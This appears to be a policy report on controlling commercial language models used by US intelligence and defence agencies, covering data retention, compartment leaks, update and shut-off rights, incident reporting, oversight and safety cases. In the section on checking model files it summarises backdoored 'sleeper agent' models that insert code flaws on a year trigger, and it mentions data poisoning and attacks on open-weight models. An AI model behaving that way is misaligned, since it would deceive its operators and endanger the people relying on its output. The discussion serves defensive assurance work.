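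Doctrine is fairly safe to train on, but intercepted messages would be riskier because a fine-tuned model contains no separate copy of each document for anyone to delete. If the five-year retention limit expires on one message out of a million, the agency cannot reliably remove its influence without retraining, and might have to discard the model. The interim guidance nevertheless applies the rules on searching, keeping and sharing when an agency fine-tunes a model on information about Americans, and the search rules may then cover every prompt. Feldman thinks these rules make no sense for a system that doesn't look up records, and that they push agencies towards commercial models they cannot inspect. He proposes a safe harbour for models that pass tests for memorisation and filter personal details from their answers. The rules would then apply to the answers users see rather than to the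 training data.

The diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy relies heavily on tests. Models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, especially text that is unusual or appears often, and an informant's name may be both. If testers try 3,000 random prompts and see no leak, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, which would mean twenty leaks a day at 20,000 prompts a day. A disloyal employee also wouldn't choose prompts at random. A small and falling leak rate may be tolerable for privacy, which is Feldman's subject, but not for the names of secret sources. It is safer to keep such material out of the weights and let the model read it only when a task requires it.

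Assistants that remember earlier conversations create a smaller version of the same problem. A note saved during one task can reappear in another months later. Someone can delete the note, unlike a change to the weights, but only if they know it exists.

### Compartments and source trails

Agencies divide their most sensitive secrets into compartments, and a person needs separate permission for each. Suppose one compartment contains the reports of a harbour official who secretly works for the United States. An analyst without access to that compartment asks a model that can read all of them when a ship will sail, and the model replies, "Thursday, after the second inspection". The answer doesn't name the official, but if only three people at the port knew about the second inspection, anyone who sees the answer learns that one of them is informing the United States.

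A filter on the model's answers would probably miss this, because the sentence contains no secret words. It is more reliable to check access earlier, when the software decides which documents to fetch for the user. The software can't do this for documents used to fine-tune a model, because they have all influenced every answer. Feldman reads the Pentagon's rules as requiring anyone who uses such a model to have clearance for the entire training set.

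The Intelligence Community guidance does not authorise an agency to share with another agency a model trained on its own collected information. But NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, gave agencies 120 days to start joint exchanges of data and models "accessible across multiple enclaves", meaning separately protected parts of their networks. Agencies can follow both documents if they exchange only models never trained on secret material, but the memorandum doesn't set that limit.

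Prompts may also need to be kept secret. When an agency searches data on a seller's own system, the seller may learn what the agency is looking for. Under ODNI's framework, agencies are supposed to consider possible access to their search terms.

Analysts also have to show where a claim came from, so that a reader can judge how far to trust it. A model that answers from its training has no document to cite. A model may also cite three reports that all repeat the same harbour official's claim and describe it as confirmed by three sources. The interim guidance calls for agencies to explore ways of marking information about Americans so that they can trace it to "the model and activity used to generate the information". Such marking would help an investigator find the prompt that produced the broker's profile, but the next analyst could not tell from it whether the data on clinic visits came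 from the broker's phone or the spouse's.

### Which intelligence agencies use commercial models

OpenAI requires a new agreement before the NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies can use its services. No such agreement appears to be public, and the condition does not cover other companies' services, which the NSA has also used. In June, parts of the agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model because of the supply chain dispute, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*.

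DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that by August a senior NSA official wanted access to "all" AI models. The agency has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models. Its deputy director did not name the companies taking part. An agreement should separate access for testing from use on intercepted messages, for instance by requiring that test accounts have no connection to live intelligence data.

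### The privacy terms of NSPM-11

NSPM-11 forbids national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. A fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, called civil liberties "non-negotiable". But the ban forbids what the law already forbids, so if the broker's profile is lawful, the memorandum permits it. It also gives the broker no right to enforce in court.

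In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC objects mainly that NSPM-11 has nothing comparable to the framework that came with the Biden-era memorandum it replaced. That framework set out prohibited uses, high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and minimum safeguards. EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", when the law protects other people too. If the broker is a permanent resident, Order 12333 still applies, since NSPM-11 doesn't amend it, but the wording could mislead an official who reads only the newer document.

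*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* is less critical of the memorandum. In it, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change but doubts that everyone will trust this White House to carry out the accountability terms. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum draws a line against unlawful surveillance without settling who decides where that line falls. He wants Congress to decide. That seems right for the broker's case, where the missing rule is about combining lawful records, and following the existing rules more carefully would not fill the gap.

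It is unclear whether the older guidance is still in force. NSPM-11 rescinded the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance", which could include the framework and perhaps the interim guidance that relies on it. Yet the Intelligence Community's *SI Ethics* page lists both, with "AI" in their titles changed to "SI" for "super intelligence", the administration's new term. The updated titles suggest that the agencies still use the documents. NSPM-11 also called for a new governance policy by 3 September, which could restore some of what EPIC says is missing.

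### Controls an inspector could test

Analysts should record the purpose of every search before it runs. An AI agent may turn one question into 400 searches, and all of them should carry the analyst's purpose, because a model that writes its own justifications can produce one for any search. To check the recorded purposes, a tester could take 200 searches, swap the purposes on half of them, and ask a reviewer to identify the swaps. If the reviewer does no better than chance, the purposes are too vague to limit which searches are allowed.

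Joining data needs its own approval. The software has a record of which data sets it has opened, so it can wait for an official other than the analyst to agree before it links an American to records from a second one. This would make ODNI's optional safeguard compulsory and extend it to public posts and the agency's own files. Until the official agrees, the software would have to withhold detailed movements as well as names. In *Chatrie*, Google at first gave the police location data without names, and the second batch still showed trips to private homes, a school and a hospital. Testers can spread records of an invented American across three data sets on a training system, ask the software about a ship, and check whether it returns a profile of that person without anyone's approval.

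Some findings about Americans will turn up anyway. Rules for handling them should be written beforehand, because an analyst who has just read about the clinic visits is badly placed to decide whether they matter. A plan to bomb the port would go to the FBI at once. Evidence of a minor offence is a harder case, because if agencies may pass it on freely, they have a reason to look for it while claiming another purpose. The clinic visits should be deleted from the answer and from any saved copy.

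When classified information is held in compartments, the software has to apply each user's permissions before the model sees a document. A tester can check this by asking the same question many times from an account without access to a secret report, first with the report in the system and then without it. The answers will vary a little, but each answer should be about as common in one set as in the other. If an answer such as "Thursday" becomes more common when the report is present, information from the report is leaking, even if the model never quotes it.

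Each factual claim in an answer should link to the passage that supports it, and the software should label anything else as the model's inference. Checkers could take 300 claims at random and count how many are supported by their linked passages. They should also trace reports that agree back to their origin, so that several reports based on the same source, such as one harbour official, count as one.

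All of this depends on a log that an inspector can read. It should record the question, the purpose, the data sets opened, the documents fetched, any approval and the answer. The log will contain secrets and personal details, so few people should have access, but at least one inspector needs permission for every compartment it covers. To test the log, the agency could give that inspector the name of the invented American and one working day to find every answer that mentioned them and every record used to produce those answers.

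## Updates, shut-off and outside checks after deployment

An official who approves an AI system approves it as it exists that day. Within days, the integrator may have reworded its instructions, the developer may have adjusted a classifier, and someone may have connected a new database. If the model, instructions, classifiers, data and connected tools each change once a month, the system changes about 60 times a year, or roughly every six days. By the time a month-long test ends, the version tested will no longer be in use.

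Even a small edit can do harm. If an engineer added "Keep the summary under 200 words" to the port tool's instructions, the summary would have room for only six of the nine ships mentioned in the reports. Testing the model by itself would not reveal the problem, because its weights are the same ones that passed 3,000 trials.

### Sorting changes by what they can break

Change control is the set of rules on who may alter a fielded system and what they must retest first. These rules should depend on what a change could break, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect.

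| What changes | What to test again | Who approves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server software or hardware | A fixed set of prompts, to confirm that the answers still match | The system's operator |
| The integrator's instructions or retrieval software | Old and new versions on the same batches, and users' access permissions | The government's test lead |
| Classifiers or their thresholds | Wrong refusals and wrong compliance | The official in charge of the behaviour specification, with the developer |
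| Data sources | Answers that draw on the new data, and who can see it | The data's owner and the test lead |
| The model's version, or further training | The full mission test, including attacks | The person who accepts the mission risk |
| A tool that acts on the output | The whole chain, in an exercise | The person who accepts the mission risk, with the tool's owner |
| The purpose or the users | Everything, as for a new system | The person who accepts the mission risk, with a new signature |

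Testers can save time by running the old and new versions on the same batches and studying only the batches where the results differ. Suppose an edit to the instructions changes the results on 40 of 3,000 batches, and the new version does worse on 30 of those. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least that bad for the new one would occur only about once in 900 tests, so the testers should reject the edit.

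Changes that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable one. If each change is allowed to raise the failure rate by 0.05 percentage points, twenty of them could raise it from 0.1% to 1.1% even though every one passed. Testers should compare each new version with the one the official originally approved, as well as with the previous version.

Strict rules also delay urgent fixes. If an enemy has found a way to hide ships from the model, analysts remain vulnerable to it during the two weeks a fix waits for approval. An operator could install an urgent fix at once, provided the software returns to the old version after 72 hours unless the testers have passed the new one.

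Rollback means returning to an old version of a system, and pinning means keeping it on one version until somebody decides to move it. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, warn that even a beneficial update can change what a model gets wrong, so a buyer without strong rollback and pinning rights depends on the supplier's timetable. Rollback is safest when the operator stores the weights, instructions, classifiers and tool settings together as one numbered release, because nobody has tested an old model with the current instructions.

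### Two claims to control the same updates

The White House and OpenAI have published conflicting positions on who controls updates. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and will update its classifiers itself. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen and Horowitz both connect the memorandum's requirement to the Anthropic dispute.

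The memorandum's exception for government approval may apply to all of the verbs in the sentence or only to "materially modify". If it applies only to modification, a company could never hold a shut-off switch, even with the government's agreement. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), supports applying the exception to all of the verbs, since it rules out disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval". But it also omits the word "materially", and a fact sheet cannot amend a memorandum.

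The word "capability" is also a problem, because a company that promises never to use its switch still has the capability to use it. But the White House lets agencies meet the requirement "through contractual clauses or other means", so a promise may be enough.

The conflict could arise over a routine update. OpenAI might lower the threshold at which its classifier blocks questions about explosives after seeing a new kind of misuse among ChatGPT's public users. If it made the same change on the classified network, a bomb disposal team might find twice as many of its questions blocked. Because the memorandum defines neither "degrade" nor "materially", the Pentagon could say the update degraded the system while OpenAI described it as maintaining its own safeguards.

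Anthropic's old arrangement nearly met the requirement, since the company could neither reach deployed copies of Claude nor update them without the Pentagon's approval. OpenAI would have to change more because it runs its safeguards on live requests.

Joint approval is the simplest way to reconcile the two positions. OpenAI would decide what goes into an update, and the Pentagon would decide whether it goes live. This works until the Pentagon rejects an update that OpenAI considers essential. For example, users might be able to evade the old classifier by writing in Farsi, while the updated one blocks too many legitimate translations. Joint approval doesn't settle which side should yield in that case.

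The Pentagon could reduce such disputes by approving minor updates in advance. The two sides could keep a test set of 10,000 labelled requests on the classified network. They could agree that OpenAI may install any update that changes no more than 10 of the classifier's decisions on those requests, and none on a short list of critical subjects such as treating wounds. Any other update would need separate Pentagon approval.

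For the disputes that remain, the government could keep a tested fallback version, the last complete release that both sides approved, on servers it controls. OpenAI could then change or withdraw its current release, and users would still have a working system. But the government might run an old version with known weaknesses despite OpenAI's objections. The agreement could limit the fallback to uses that both sides had approved and require a named official to sign an approval for each 30 days it stays in service.

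An emergency stop is necessary because the developer may learn of a dangerous fault before the government does. OpenAI would send an alert, and a government duty officer would have fifteen minutes to suspend the affected use or record a reason for continuing. OpenAI could not suspend use itself, so this arrangement satisfies even the strict reading of NSPM-11. If OpenAI could suspend use, but only for faults on a list agreed beforehand, the arrangement would satisfy only the looser reading.

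These arrangements work best together. Under them, OpenAI remains in charge of designing its safeguards but can no longer change live ones alone. NSPM-11 probably rules out such changes anyway, if "full discretion" means what it appears to mean.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, predicts that agencies will turn the memorandum's policies into contract terms. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against those policies. An agency head may keep such a company for up to a year if national security requires it, so a supplier that nobody can replace is less likely to lose its contract. The agency head must report the exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

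### Replacing a supplier

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the best public example of how long it takes to replace a model. Hegseth's order of 27 February allowed up to six months. Vincent reported in September that classified work was expected to finish moving by October, about a month after that deadline. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any comparison of error rates before and after the move, so outsiders cannot tell whether the replacements do the same work as well as Claude did.

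The agreements announced on 1 May gave the Pentagon more suppliers, and NSPM-11 tells agencies to bring in models from several vendors quickly. Nguyen sees this as a hedge against any one company becoming a choke point. But the eight companies can't all replace one another, because some mainly host other companies' models. And if analysts reach every model through Maven, a dispute with Palantir could cut off their access to all of them.

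A second model is also less of a safeguard if it makes the same mistakes. If two models each miss 2% of weapons ships and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only one ship in 2,500, but if they always miss the same ships, the second model catches nothing the first one missed. Horowitz also asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. Excluding Anthropic leaves the Pentagon with fewer suppliers, which the policy on multiple vendors is supposed to prevent.

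Wei and Shu propose a design that lets the state replace any commercial model. Each model returns its answers in a common format to government-owned software. That software assigns each task to a model, applies the government's limits, records the version and prompt, and holds back any serious action until an authorised person approves it. If a model becomes unavailable, the software sends the task to another model or switches to a reduced mode. For the port summary, a reduced mode might be a keyword search that lists every report mentioning weapons, which is slower to read but needs no language model.

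The proposal is sensible engineering, but Wei and Shu argue for it without experiments and withhold its internal mechanisms as trade secrets. A common format makes it easy to plug in a new model, but the new model may make different errors from the old one, so the full mission test is still necessary. The design also gives the state control over refusals, because Wei and Shu see a supplier's restrictions as a threat to the state's authority. That fits NSPM-11 and would remove the check that OpenAI says it provides. A less drastic version would keep the supplier's safeguards and add the government's own around them.

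A command can test whether it has a workable backup model by switching off its main model for a day during an exercise and measuring the delay and the errors. To keep analysts in practice with the backup, the command could send it 5% of routine work, or 500 of 10,000 monthly questions. This would also provide current figures on the backup's errors.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, offer a different kind of independence, because an agency can keep its own copy for years and the developer can't switch it off or change it. Defense Llama began as an open-weight model. But the agency has to maintain its copy itself, since nobody else is obliged to fix faults, and anyone with access to the weights can try to train the model to stop refusing requests. Enemies can also download the same model and spend as long as they like searching for phrases that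 make it fail. An open-weight model is therefore a good fallback for summarising reports, but a risky one for work that an enemy has reason to disrupt.

### Checking the model file

An approval applies to one version, so someone has to confirm that the file on the server is that version. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that software computes from a file. If anyone alters even one of the model's billions of weights, the hash will almost certainly change. The developer computes the hash and signs it with a secret key. After the transfer to the classified network, the buyer computes the hash again and checks the signature with the developer's public key.

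The servers should repeat the check each time they load the model. The instructions, classifiers and any weights from further training need signatures as well, because somebody who can edit those can change the model's answers without touching the original file. Some file formats can contain code that runs when a computer opens the file, so it is safer to accept only formats that store nothing but numbers and labels.

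A valid signature is evidence of who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the file was sound when it was signed. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A developer could sign such a model in good faith, and it would pass every later signature check.

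Buyers can also ask for a record of the model's origin, including the base model, the sources of its training data and who altered it. This record narrows the search for the cause when something goes wrong, and it exposes a supplier that has relabelled somebody else's model. But the developer writes most of it, and a list of data sources will not reveal one poisoned document among millions. Only testing can address the government's fear that a future model might arrive already sabotaged, though it cannot rule sabotage out.

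### What counts as an incident

When a system fails, the people who can fix or stop it need to hear about it. NSPM-11 defines AI incident response as preparing for, detecting, analysing, repairing and recovering from "performance degradation or data loss or spillage", including malfunctions and attacks. Spillage means secret data has reached a system or person not cleared for it.

That list of steps does not include telling anyone. The term also appears only in the definitions in the memorandum's public text, so that text creates no duty to report an incident. The classified annex that was due by 3 September may contain such a duty.

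The definition also leaves out several kinds of harm. A model that builds a profile of the Houston broker from lawful files has worked correctly, even if the use is wrongful. A model that has missed 2% of weapons ships since its first day hasn't degraded. If Maven passed on an outdated record of the school in Minab and was working as Palantir built it to, that was arguably not a malfunction either. The definition also excludes harm caused by an officer trusting the software too much, because that trust is not a property of the software.

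Older Pentagon rules partly cover this gap by requiring personnel to report possible violations of the law of war and questionable intelligence activities. But they depend on somebody suspecting a violation, and the broker's profile may break no rule. A better trigger for reporting is an event that an operator can recognise without first deciding who was at fault, and a contract might specify such events.

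| Reportable event | Deadline | Recipients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A death, injury or arrest after a decision that used the system, if anyone suspects a mistake | 1 hour to the commander; 24 hours to the others | The commander, the inspector general and the developer's cleared staff |
| Use outside the approved purpose, even if every answer was correct | 24 hours | The inspector general and the agency's civil liberties officer |
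| Secret data in an answer to someone without access | 1 hour | The security office |
| An unapproved change or a failed signature check | 1 hour | The person who accepts the mission risk |
| A serious error that somebody caught in time | 7 days | The test team and the developer's cleared staff |

Commanders' staff may have little time for reporting during a war, so urgent reports can be one line long and near misses can wait a week. Near misses are worth collecting because they are much more common than disasters and often have the same causes. The developer's copy can leave out the mission. An engineer can start work from "The model ignores Arabic reports after the thirtieth", which reveals nothing about the port.

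A lack of reports can be a warning sign. If tests suggest that a system gives 200 wrong answers a month, and people notice and report only one in ten, about 20 reports should come in each month. A month with none almost certainly means that people have stopped reporting.

### Who can check from outside

An inspector general investigates a department from within and reports to both its head and Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general has cleared investigators who can read classified logs, so secrecy is less of an obstacle for that office than for most outsiders. But the Secretary can block an investigation that touches on intelligence or operational plans, and must then explain the decision to Congress. The President can also dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did with the Pentagon's in January 2025. An inspector general can recommend, but not order, that a command stop using a system.

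Congressional committees have more power, since they can compel testimony and Congress can cut off funding. Members of the armed services and intelligence committees can see a lot of classified information, but few of their staff have both the clearances and the skill to judge a test of a language model, and members usually can't tell the public what they learn. Members of other committees see much less. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that Senator Warren called for hearings on NSPM-11. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers had criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc".

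An executive order of 20 November 2026 may make congressional oversight harder. ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026) explains that contractors must consult the administration about questions from Congress and withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Companies that disobey could lose their contracts. Crowell & Moring says the order also covers subcontractors, so it applies to a developer that supplies its model through an integrator. The White House says it is protecting contractors from harassment. The order came weeks before Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027, and they had made government contracts a main target for investigation.

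Executive privilege has limits, which courts may have to define. For now, a committee that asks for error rates and incident counts will have a stronger case than one that asks for a company's emails with the White House, because the figures reveal little about private advice to the President.

Courts can order the government to stop, but somebody has to sue first. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared surveillance could not sue because they could not show that it would certainly affect them. The broker in Houston would have the same problem. Even if a person has proof, the government may withhold the evidence as a state secret, which can end the case. Lawsuits have still produced some of the best public information on these systems. Anthropic's case established who could reach a deployed copy of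 Claude, and The Intercept's suit forced the release of the prototype contracts.

Evaluators with security clearances from outside the command could test the working system, which judges and members of Congress can't do. NSPM-11 suggests that agencies and companies might hold joint exercises in which they attack models, and it calls for an AI test range if money is available. Nguyen points out that this brings testing into the national security agencies, whereas the Biden administration assigned it to a civilian standards body. The change gives testers better access to secret missions but makes them less independent. An evaluator who finds a serious fault usually can't publish it, and the office that bought the system may decide whether the evaluator gets another contract. It would help to appoint evaluators for fixed terms of several years and require them to send every result to the inspector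 general.

### The accord and the bills

Developers have promised another outside check. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In December the White House announced deadlines for these commitments, listing SpaceX in place of xAI. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

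The December deadline is for hiring the auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that no date is set for them to finish their work. The companies only "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

The published commitments do not extend the audits to classified use. An auditor would need security clearances and the Pentagon's permission to examine a deployed copy. Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which host models on classified networks, are not signatories, and neither is Palantir. An audit could still help the Pentagon indirectly, because a developer that is careless in testing and signing its commercial updates may well be careless with its classified ones.

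Two weeks before the accord, a coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), argued that audits must be mandatory as well as independent. Congress has moved slowly on this. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of them would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and accept outside audits.

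*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more recent proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. All three place their main duties on developers, so they would probably affect classified use only through the model that the developer supplies. The annual defence bill, by contrast, governs the Pentagon directly.

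| Measure | Who checks | Does it reach classified use? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | An auditor that each company hires | Not under the published commitments |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations, without binding federal safety standards | Probably only through the supplied model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations, with federal approval before release | Probably only through the supplied model; a version made solely for the government might not count as a release |
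| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Probably only through the supplied model, though tests before internal use could catch a government-only version |
| Defence bill for fiscal 2027 | Whoever Congress names | Yes, for any AI rule that it applies to classified systems |

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the earliest view of a model, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A victim's family probably could not use this provision after a mistaken strike, because courts have often shielded military contractors from such claims.

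The defence bill could do the most for classified systems. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains the year's Intelligence Authorization Act, so one law could set rules for both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to use the defence bill for that purpose. Nguyen wants Congress to write the memorandum's accountability terms into law and to pay for independent evaluation.

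A short, useful provision would require each agency to tell the armed services and intelligence committees every three months how many changes it had made to each system, how many of those changes it had tested, how many incidents its staff had reported, and which tests it had waived. The agency would also publish the totals, which would not identify targets or informants but would let the public see, for example, whether it had tested only two of 60 changes.

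## Building and approving a safety case

Error rates and incident reports matter only if someone uses them to decide whether a system is good enough to go into use. Missiles, aircraft and explosives have gone through this kind of decision for decades. Safety engineers list what could go wrong, rate how bad and how likely each outcome is, and reduce the risk. An official of sufficient rank then accepts or rejects the remaining risk.

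### From a hazard to a signature

The American version of this method is MIL-STD-882E, a military standard that the Department of Defense set out in *System Safety* (2012). It is still in use, and the U.S. Air Force (2026) issued a supplement in May that builds on it. The standard distinguishes a hazard from a mishap, which is the harmful event that a hazard can lead to. For example, a database that lists a clinic as a command post is a hazard, and a strike on the clinic is the mishap. In *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, Hales (2023) describes a September 2023 amendment that added civilian harm to the standard's definitions.

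Engineers rate each hazard's severity and probability, which together give a risk level. A catastrophic mishap could kill somebody, disable them totally and permanently, or cost $10 million or more. A critical one could put three people in hospital, and a marginal one could make somebody miss a day's work. Probability runs from "frequent", meaning likely to happen often in the life of the system, down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million.

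| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A single death is enough for the highest rating on the severity scale, so a strike that kills one guard gets the same rating as one that kills 157 people at a school. The Pentagon lets programmes adapt the scales with formal approval, and a programme for choosing targets would have good reason to ask for another level.

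The standard also ranks the ways to reduce a risk. The best is a design that removes the hazard, followed by design changes that make the mishap less likely or less severe, then devices that interrupt it, then warnings. Procedures and training rank last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone when a mishap could kill or maim someone. Having an officer review every target is a procedure, so under the Pentagon's standard it should not be the only protection against a wrong strike.

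Someone has to accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it. According to NDIA (2015), a defence industry association, Pentagon rules let the programme manager accept medium and low risks, while serious risks went to an official at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes. High risks went to the component acquisition executive, who heads purchasing for a whole service such as the Army. The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) replaced that part of the rules, but the U.S. Air Force (2023) still had one of its centres keep a database of risks accepted at the top two levels. For serious and high risks, a user representative of the same rank as the official must also agree.

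Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to show that a language model's failure rate is below one in a million, and nobody is likely to run that many. A hazard that could kill will therefore seldom be rated below serious, so the decision will usually fall to someone above the programme manager.

### How much the software controls

Engineers can use the records of similar valves to estimate how often a valve will fail. Most software has no comparable record, and the standard states that the probability of software failure "cannot be based on historical data". It therefore bases the amount of checking on how severe a mishap could be and how much control the software has.

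| Software control category | What the software does | Checks required if a failure could kill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, with no planned way for anyone to step in | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Leaves time for an independent safeguard to step in, or shows information that an operator must act on at once | The same as for category 1 |
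| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Needs somebody to complete its commands, or informs a critical decision that several independent safeguards protect | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety tests |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator, who does not have to act to avoid a mishap | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that matters to safety | None |

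A language model fits this scheme badly. Nobody can review its billions of weights the way an engineer reviews a program's code, and nobody wrote a detailed design for its behaviour. The standard allows for unfinished checks, but if a system could kill and its analysis is incomplete, the programme must record the software's contribution to the risk as high for category 1 or 2 and serious for category 3. The programme manager then has to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal request for somebody to accept the risk without it.

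A supplier has to follow the standard only if the contract requires it. The clauses OpenAI has published don't mention the standard, though the unpublished ones may.

### Claim, argument, evidence and doubt

A list of rated hazards may not show why the ratings should be believed. The British armed forces address this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's guidance for its buyers, requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

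A safety case might claim that reviewers will notice when a model labels a clinic as a command post. The argument might be that reviewers check a recent image the model never used, and the evidence might be an exercise in which reviewers with such images caught 54 of 60 mislabeled clinics planted as a test. But the images may be as old as the database, or reviewers who had thirty minutes in the exercise may get only five in a war. Engineers call such doubts defeaters because they can undermine the claim even if all the evidence is true. The team must answer each defeater with more evidence or a limit on use. If it can do neither, it must report the doubt in writing to the person who signs the approval.

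The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Defence Standard 00-56, 2023) requires British programmes to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This generally means continuing to reduce it until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If a risk is intolerable, programmes must reduce it whatever the cost. The American standard instead has programmes reduce a risk to the lowest acceptable level that cost, schedule and performance allow. Suppose fresh satellite images would cost £3 million a year and halve the chance of a wrong strike. An American official could accept the higher risk because the budget was short, but a British official who declined to buy the images would have to show that £3 million was grossly too much to pay for the lives at stake.

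The British standard also leaves more to the supplier. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, describes an earlier version as goal-based, meaning the supplier had to produce the safety argument and a variety of evidence for it. This approach suits a new technology for which nobody has agreed on the right tests. But it depends heavily on the reviewer's skill, whereas an American reviewer with a fixed table can quickly see if a box is empty.

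The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, adds a duty to look for hazards that the AI introduces and to include them in the wider safety case. Suppliers must provide evidence in proportion to the stakes, and AI that helps deliver lethal force gets special attention. The gravest ethical risks go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

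JSP 936 also recognises "assurance risk", the risk that the checks themselves are inadequate, and forbids adopting AI where that risk is too great. The American standard turns missing checks into a risk rating, which a senior official may accept. The British rule is better, because an official who accepts a risk nobody has been able to measure is mostly guessing. But the ministry may not apply it strictly, since the cover note calls the rules an "aiming point" and lets teams that fall short carry on if they understand the risk and plan to comply. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* says that every major part of the ministry has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. The ministry does not appear to have published a safety case for a language model, so outsiders can't see what those officers would accept.

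### A model that proposes targets

Suppose a headquarters wants a language model to read intelligence reports about the area around a port and propose buildings to strike. The safety case would begin with the use and its conditions:

- The model proposes fixed military sites, never vehicles or people.
- It runs as one numbered release, with its instructions and retrieval software.
- It makes at most 2,000 proposals over six months, from reports in English and Arabic.
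- A reviewer has thirty minutes for each proposal and a recent image from a source the model did not use.
- The software has no connection to any weapon.

The main claim is that, under these conditions, the headquarters is less likely to strike a protected site or miss a warning with the model than without it. Three hazards could make this claim false.

| Hazard | Evidence needed | Doubt that could defeat it |
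| --- | --- | --- |
| The model proposes a protected site, such as a clinic | How many protected sites it proposes in tests, and how many of them reviewers catch at working speed | The reviewers' images may share a source with the model's data |
| The model trusts outdated data, such as an entry for a barracks that is now a school | A random sample of database entries, compared with new images | Somebody may "confirm" an old entry by copying it |
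| The model omits a true warning, such as a report that a launcher is about to fire on a camp | How many planted warnings analysts miss with the model and without it | Analysts may stop reading the original reports |

Any of the three could kill people, so all are catastrophic. For the first, suppose tests find that one in 200 proposed sites is protected. The team adds a block that withholds any site whose current use nobody has confirmed in the past 30 days. Tests show that the block stops 90% of the wrong proposals. Reviewers catch 90% of the rest.

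- Protected sites among 2,000 proposals: 2,000 ÷ 200 = 10
- Left after the block: 10 × 0.1 = 1
- Left after review: 1 × 0.1 = 0.1

An expected 0.1 wrong approvals means roughly a 10% chance of at least one in the six months. That likelihood arguably counts as "remote", which makes the risk "serious". Without the block, reviewers would let one through on average, which would make the likelihood "occasional" and the risk "high". This estimate holds only if reviewers catch the errors that get past the block as reliably as they catch the others. Those errors may be harder to catch, so testers should measure reviewers' performance on them separately. The person who signs also needs the same figure for analysts working without the model.

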